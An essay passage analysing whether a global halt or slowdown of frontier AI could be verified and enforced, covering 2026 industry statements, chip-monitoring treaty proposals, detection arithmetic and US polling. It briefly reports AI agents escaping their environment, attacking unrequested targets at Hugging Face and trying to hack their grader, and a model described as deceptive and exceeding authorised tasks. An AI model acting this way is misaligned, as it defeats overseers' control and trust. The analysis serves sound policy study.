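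A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that developers who are behind in a race pose the greater safety risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results. The experiment used a simplified game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies.

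### Koonin's argument from self-interest

Koonin supports his claim that states keep only agreements that require little sacrifice with two comparisons. The first is with climate policy. Governments negotiated agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, but emissions kept exceeding their goals. Some countries withdrew and others quietly revised their targets. He argues that this happened because cutting emissions hurts identifiable groups immediately, while the benefits come late and also go to countries that did nothing. He expects restraint on AI to be even harder, because a state that holds back also accepts a military disadvantage.

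His second comparison is with arms control. Non-proliferation slowed but did not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and it succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Signatories repeatedly violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Companies and governments evaded export controls by routing goods through third countries or developing their own versions.

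He adds that an agreement would burden democracies more than authoritarian states. Democracies have open research and independent courts, so outsiders could see whether they complied. Authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply. The agreement would then restrain the competitors of the states that worry him most, but not those states themselves.

The climate comparison is weaker than it looks. A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage from its emissions, so it can gain by polluting even if it accepts the science, whereas a country that loses control of a superintelligence suffers along with everyone else. Climate policy must also change how nearly 200 countries produce energy, food and steel, while frontier AI depends on a few developers, mostly in two countries. However, these differences matter only if governments believe that losing control is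 a serious possibility. Koonin's point about military advantage still holds for a government that expects to keep control.

The arms-control record partly supports the case for an agreement to slow AI. An agreement that slowed AI as much as non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons would help someone who wants several extra years for safety research. And if non-proliferation worked because of pressure, governments can also use pressure to deter defection from an AI agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes doing this by threatening to throttle China's AI progress. Koonin's own rule also leaves room for agreements that require little sacrifice from either side.

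The point about unequal compliance is harder to answer because it depends on what inspectors could detect. But China also has reason to doubt that the United States would keep its word, since democracies can openly leave an agreement, as the United States did with the Paris climate agreement.

### From January to September 2026

In his January essay, Amodei described the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which authoritarian states would carry on whatever the democracies did. He thought powerful AI emerged almost spontaneously from enough data and computation. By June, in the post by Favaro and Clark, his company, Anthropic, was more open to a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially only days earlier to go public.

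On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks Washington to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, left open whether anyone should use such tools to slow down. If the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, the tools could provide a way to penalise those who refuse to slow down. If it is an assurance game, they could give each competitor confidence that the others will slow down too.

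A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Reporters in Congress asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he would discuss decelerating AI with the White House. *AI #179 Part 2* reports that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but saw a need to pace development as models became more capable.

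The question became more urgent that summer, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

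In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

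Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, as Amodei had done at Anthropic, and said the company did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

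### Trump's dismissal and the charge of regulatory capture

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. His view mattered because much of Amodei's plan requires government action. Competing companies that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law, and only governments can negotiate with China. Trump did not reject the whole plan, though, and before the end of September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

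Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has often drawn this accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and is willing to grant that his concern is genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while describing a market worth $30 trillion. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between Anthropic's outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because the supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

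A rule is not bad just because a company benefits from it, and the Hugging Face attack happened regardless of what Anthropic gains from talking about it. But the suspicion is relevant to how a slowdown would work. If every developer slows equally, their ranking stays roughly as it was when they agreed, and the ranking in September favoured Anthropic. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would win time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The support of Altman and Musk, whose companies would be held behind Anthropic, somewhat weakens the suspicion, though posting on social media required no sacrifice from them.

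### Companies that held back alone

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

This contradicts the claim that no company ever holds back alone. No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and its competitors were free to release theirs. But holding back was fairly easy in this case. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and another accident so soon after the one involving Hugging Face would have been very expensive. OpenAI also gave up less by withholding a finished model than it would have by stopping work on the next one. The successor, GPT-6.2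 Astra, came out in November and roughly matched Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI had lost some weeks of sales but, as far as anyone can tell, little of its competitive position.

Anthropic went further and slowed its own model development. At the end of November it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals must do the same.

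Companies do hold back on their own, for weeks at a time. This fits the Armstrong model, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety, but only up to the point where a rival would overtake it. None of these companies has given up frontier development or paused long enough to lose its place.

### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei moved from allowing at most a "slight moderation" in January to demanding a slower pace in September. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

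He changed his mind about negotiating with China, though he still saw it as a rival. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop developing advanced AI. In September he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, and a still harder one would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

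The second payoff table shows why a modest slowdown is easier to agree on than a halt. Suppose that pausing while the other side races is worth 0.8 instead of 0, because the state that slows down falls only slightly behind. If the other numbers stay the same, A should pause when it thinks the chance that B will pause is more than one in six, rather than more than one in two. A mild slowdown would presumably also make both sides less safe than a full pause, so the real threshold would be higher than one in six.

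Amodei still wanted the United States to stay ahead. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Two days after the essay appeared, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had attacked it. A freelance policy adviser complained in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that nobody could expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The terms are probably a bigger obstacle than the tone. Salib thinks China will not accept any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and Amodei was offering a slowdown that preserved the American lead. In his plan, that lead gives American companies time to be careful if China refuses to cooperate,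 but the harder the United States works to secure that time, the less China gains by agreeing.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would reverse the order. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would have the United States pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is sensible in an assurance game, because a costly pause should make China more confident that the United States will keep its side. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up. The pause would also reassure China only if it could tell that American companies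 had stopped training models, rather than just stopped announcing them.

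## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

To know whether another country has stopped training AI models, a government needs signs it can look for. Nuclear weapons programs produce many. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which governments can track through the supply chain, and enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph. Testing a bomb shakes the ground and can leave traces in the air. Koonin argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can do its job only because of these signs. Even so, Iraq, Libya and North Korea each evaded it for a time.

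In his account, AI offers inspectors nothing similar. Researchers have published the methods, chips are available from shops and cloud companies, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. A data centre that trains language models looks much like one that forecasts the weather or selects advertisements. He calls training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster of chips "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload". He thinks even biological weapons are easier to detect, since companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

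Koonin is clearly right about software, since no inspector could recall every copy of K3 or make researchers forget how to build a transformer. But a halt has to prevent developers from training new models, and training requires chips.

### An agreement built around chips

The most detailed plan for using chips this way comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two of them, Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett, also proposed the Halt. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the inspections. The restrictions could last for decades.

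The plan would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The plan would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, but people could keep using them.

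These limits are very strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training Grok-3 took more than a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

Next, owners would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. The draft treaty allows 120 days for this, although Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take two years.

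The threshold was set at 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, it could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. K3 is too large for the memory of 16 H100s, but many other open-weight models fit, so the owner of such a cluster could exceed the limit on further training without having to declare the chips.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the data centres, they would check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

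Controlling chips would not be enough for long, because better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research on more efficient training, on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many distant sites. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. Still, the research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

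A coalition member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The approval process is a weakness because the coalition's executive council would decide by consensus. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious.

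### How big a secret training run would be

How hard a training run is to hide depends mostly on how many chips it uses. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring a data centre's total to roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so this cluster would need about 140 megawatts. That requires heavy transmission lines, which satellites can see. The table below applies the same calculation to smaller clusters. Its training times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed, as in Scher and colleagues' estimates, and its last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

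| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 4 months | 32 years | difficult |

Koonin does not say how much text his 70-billion-parameter model would be trained on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, or word fragment. The model would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP with 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 6 × 10^24 with 15 trillion. A thousand chips could do the larger run in ten weeks using 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital, so satellites would be of little help in detecting it.

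His example is therefore a good objection to the agreement as Scher and colleagues wrote it, since their ban covers runs that 1,000 chips can finish in 12 days, but a much weaker objection to a halt at the frontier. A developer trying to reach 10^26 FLOP within a few months would need about 10,000 H100s, and intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of that size. A higher threshold would be easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous models, especially as training methods improve. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the same amount of computation will need less power.

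The cluster in Koonin's example is also rented, so the company that owns it knows who rented how many chips and for how long. Satellite images can't show whether the cluster is running a language model or a weather forecast, but a government that wants to enforce a halt at home can ask the company. A halt is hard to verify when a government is hiding the cluster itself.

### Who has the chips

AI chips are concentrated in far fewer countries and companies than the dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions that Koonin describes as engaged in frontier development. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of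 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

This makes it easier to find the chips, but not to tell what they are used for. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and some of the models that do this are now large transformers. Koonin's point about advertising data centres is therefore a problem for inspectors even when they know where the chips are.

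Chip-making is even more concentrated. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues reported that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. For now, it would be extremely difficult for a country to make a secret stock of advanced chips from scratch.

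A country that wanted to evade a halt could divert chips made elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low figure would be enough for several frontier training runs if somebody gathered the chips in one place. China had no duty to help the United States find these chips, but it would have one under an agreement. Inspectors would still have to account for the chips already in China, and sellers' records would not identify all of the buyers.

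Chip smuggling leaves some evidence in public trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's analysts noticed the difference, but only after the chips had arrived.

### Six ways of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into a few questions: whether the owner of a declared data centre reported its work truthfully and that work was allowed, whether the owner also did unreported work, and whether the country has undeclared data centres. A cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a determined cheat is about 40 per cent.

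They describe six methods, each of which could in principle help with all of these questions.

| Method | How it works | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a record of its work | Some chips have early versions, which experts could probably hack; owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Engineers could add taps to existing chips, but must still develop the devices and the analysis |
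| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors show how much computation took place, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Researchers cannot yet reliably detect faked data and code |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and perhaps for a reward | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
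| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical methods would give the best evidence of what chips are doing, but they are the least ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for a treaty would take two to five years to develop, and would rely until then on inspectors with permanent access to the data centres.

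Giving inspectors access to a data centre could expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones. The usual answer is a sealed computer that both sides trust. The inspected company puts in its model and data, the inspectors put in their tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. States have also accepted some exposure before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

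The six methods are meant for activity involving thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement. The best available study of verification therefore provides much more support for a halt at the frontier than for a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP.

Existing models also make a halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for forbidden research. In August 2025 they did not think models were clearly good enough at research for this to matter much. Now that AI helps build its successors, a halt would probably have to restrict some inference as well as training, and inspectors would need to know far more about what people do with their models.

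### When cheating pays

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. They have to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and escapes detection, and suffers a penalty L if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, the government does better to comply when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

or, rearranged, when p is greater than G / (G + L).

If the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 100, inspectors need a better than 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If the penalty rises to 300, a chance of just over 25 per cent is enough. A modest inspection system can therefore protect an agreement if the gain from breaking it is small.

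A government may expect to gain much more from superintelligence. If it values that gain at 1,000 and the penalty is still 100, the chance of detection has to exceed 91 per cent to deter it. At 10,000, the chance has to exceed 99 per cent, which no inspection system is likely to achieve. Koonin's argument from self-interest is strongest here, because a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance would accept almost any risk of getting caught.

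Inspectors can deter cheating with a lower chance of detection if the government fears losing control of what it builds. Suppose success is worth 1,000, losing control is a loss of 1,000, and the chance of losing control is 40 per cent. The expected gain is then 600 − 400, or 200, and the required chance of detection falls from 91 per cent to 67 per cent. If the chance of losing control is 50 per cent, the expected gain is zero and the government has no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

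Combining methods also raises the chance of exposing a secret data centre. Three independent methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would together have an 88 per cent chance, and a fourth would raise this to 94 per cent. But the methods are not fully independent. A state that picks only loyal staff for a secret project weakens both interviews and whistleblower programmes, and makes it harder for foreign spies to recruit anyone.

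The longer a secret project violates a halt, the more likely it usually is to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent each month, the project has a 47 per cent chance of being exposed within six months and a 92 per cent chance within two years. These figures are somewhat optimistic about detection, because a project that has stayed hidden for a year is probably good at hiding.

The formula also assumes that a country that cheats gains nothing if caught, so detection must come early enough to stop the project. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and inspectors may wait another day for access after the council approves. Ten thousand chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so the country could finish the model and move it before inspectors arrive. But one run of that size would not produce superintelligence,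 and a project that needed many larger runs would give inspectors more time.

### Secret state programmes

A company that wanted to break a halt would have to deceive its own government, its suppliers and many of its employees. But a government could help with the deception by controlling the electricity records, threatening potential whistleblowers and putting the chips on a military base.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state data centres probably did not exist yet. They proposed looking for them by comparing factory sales records with each country's declared chips, and by visiting every site that uses an unusual amount of power, including aluminium smelters, which could be hiding computers. A state could bury its power lines, but satellites would probably detect the digging.

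These methods should work fairly well against a secret frontier project that starts after the agreement. They would work less well if a government had already hidden chips, which it would have a motive to do as soon as talks looked serious. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites. Neither government would sign without some such protection, but it also makes a military data centre the obvious place to cheat.

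Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it because they suspect a secret project. A rumour might be enough to end a halt, so inspectors also have to reassure honest governments, which is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for such cases, from asking for an explanation to demanding that the owner temporarily switch off a cluster.

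### Enforcement by force

Penalties deter violations only if someone is willing to impose them. Under the draft agreement, members would first respond to a violation with trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these fail, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Scher and colleagues call military action a last resort and would forbid members from using it as a pretext to take territory or change a government.

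States have used sabotage and bombing against other countries' suspected weapons programs. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 a bombing campaign followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, the United Nations imposed sanctions, which did not stop its nuclear program.

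The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a halt, both have nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war that killed more people than most of the AI accidents the strike was meant to prevent. Under the draft agreement, members would not retaliate against a justified strike. But a government that had secretly broken the agreement would have little reason to respect that clause, and an innocent government would have even less. The executive council would review each strike afterwards, but because it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

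Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting matters more when enforcement could include bombing. If intelligence agencies mistake a weather centre for a secret AI project, an inspection wastes a few days and causes some embarrassment, while a bombing kills people. The threat of force also gives governments a reason to hide or defend their legal data centres, which would make governments that are complying look more suspicious.

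Force is more plausible against a smaller country that tried to build superintelligence after the United States and China had agreed to stop. But export controls and sanctions would probably be the main means of enforcement, since such a country would depend on foreign chips.

If one of the two great powers broke the halt, the most credible penalty would be for the other to resume training. A government that feared superintelligence and wanted the halt to last would lose a great deal if that happened, but one that expected to win the race and control what it built would lose very little.

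## Benefits, voters and the domestic politics of stopping

Even a halt that inspectors could verify would need lasting support from voters. Koonin's third constraint is that no government could sustain one, because too many of its citizens stand to gain from AI. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose main use is mass destruction. For most countries, giving up the bomb meant only an abstract loss. A country that stopped developing AI would forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Doctors, farmers, programmers and teachers would oppose restraint, rather than weapons scientists and defence contractors. He considers these groups "too broad and too vocal" for any administration to resist indefinitely, whatever treaty it has signed.

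The number of people who would benefit from AI doesn't establish how strongly they would oppose a halt, as this argument requires. To fight a halt, people have to notice what they are losing, blame the halt for it and care about it more than about other issues. Koonin himself attributes weak climate policy to immediate losses outweighing distant and widely shared benefits, which suggests that many people wouldn't fight a halt. The benefits of AI models that don't exist yet are distant too, and nobody knows in advance who will get them. A patient whom a future model would have cured will never know what they lost. By this reasoning, the most determined opponents of a halt would be AI companies, their investors and their suppliers. They may be powerful enough to end it, but the obstacle would then be their concentrated financial interests rather than the number of people who benefit from AI.

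### Existing models and future models

A halt on training could leave existing models in use, and these models provide the benefits that Koonin stresses are "arriving now". A radiologist could keep the software that helps her read scans, and other hospitals could still adopt it. The software would lose some of its value as its information went out of date, unless the rules allowed a little further training, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

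A halt would prevent the benefits that only more capable models can deliver, which may be the larger share. If such models could cure diseases that current ones cannot, each year of delay would mean avoidable deaths, and patients' groups would have good reason to protest. Still, politicians usually find it easier to withhold something people have never had than to take away something they use every day. A halt that spares existing models should therefore meet less resistance than Koonin expects, at least until people believe that one more training run would produce a particular cure.

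### What Americans tell pollsters

Much of the public already dislikes AI, which is an obvious objection to Koonin's argument. Koonin replies that this resistance is aimed "overwhelmingly at deployment and use", such as hiring, policing and energy consumption, and not at whether the United States should stay at the frontier. He even counts the critics as support for American leadership, since they could not sue or vote out a foreign developer. He wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Polls since then fit his description less well.

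*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". These answers are about development, although some respondents may have been thinking of how fast AI is entering their workplaces. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

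The concern for workers complicates Koonin's list of beneficiaries, because a person can gain from AI as a patient and lose from it as an employee. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Programmers and teachers, whom Koonin expects to oppose restraint, could have similar worries about future models.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances. This is the best polling evidence for Koonin's view because it distinguishes slowing development from stopping it.

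Another poll seems to show the opposite. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published on 10 September, about two-thirds of US voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The sponsors did not unveil the bill until 23 September, so respondents were judging a description and had not seen details such as its prison sentences. The two results are compatible if people see a pause until safety rules exist as slowing down, and think a ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary AI alone. In that case, the 68 per cent does not show support for stopping AI development in general.

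These percentages don't measure how much people would give up for a halt. People lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but a national halt might reduce the value of their pensions or delay a medicine they need. It might also let China catch up, and respondents who now rank competition with China low could change their minds if that happened.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

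On 3 November, Americans voted on data-centre restrictions that would mean giving up the jobs and tax revenue a data centre brings to a town. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters across the measures opposed data-centre development.

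Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

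In these votes, people were worried about local effects on electricity bills, water, noise and land use, and a company they turned away can build somewhere else. The limits also do little to prevent training, because a 25-megawatt data centre could run roughly 18,000 H100 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in less than six months even on cautious assumptions about their speed. Residents of a town that rejects a data centre can still use the same AI models, so they lose some local revenue but none of the benefits on Koonin's list.

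More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives rather than proposals from elected officials, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised, not in a random sample of the country. A statewide poll by Bowling Green State University in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Like the votes, the poll was about construction, not about the AI training done inside the centres.

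Local opposition could still slow AI development if enough states joined in, because developers need new data centres for larger training runs. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on construction, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had already tried to link data centres to AI safety with a bill that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed an AI safety law (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*). A coalition of people worried about electricity bills and people worried about superintelligence could be large but fragile, since a developer that pays for its own power plant might satisfy the first group without doing anything about superintelligence.

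### The Sanders bill

In September Sanders went further and proposed regulating AI development directly. He is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

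People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the Office of Senator Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would work towards a worldwide ban.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers both the development and deployment of superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding humans at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A regulator could therefore decide that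 the ban covered products already on sale. Removing them would provoke the opposition Koonin predicts, from people who already rely on them, and a narrower definition would avoid this.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won back Congress in November. This improves the prospects for AI regulation, but not necessarily for this bill, which comes from the party's progressive wing. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could also veto it.

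### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. In their complaint, the groups dispute the premise that AI development is inevitable. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their objection that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

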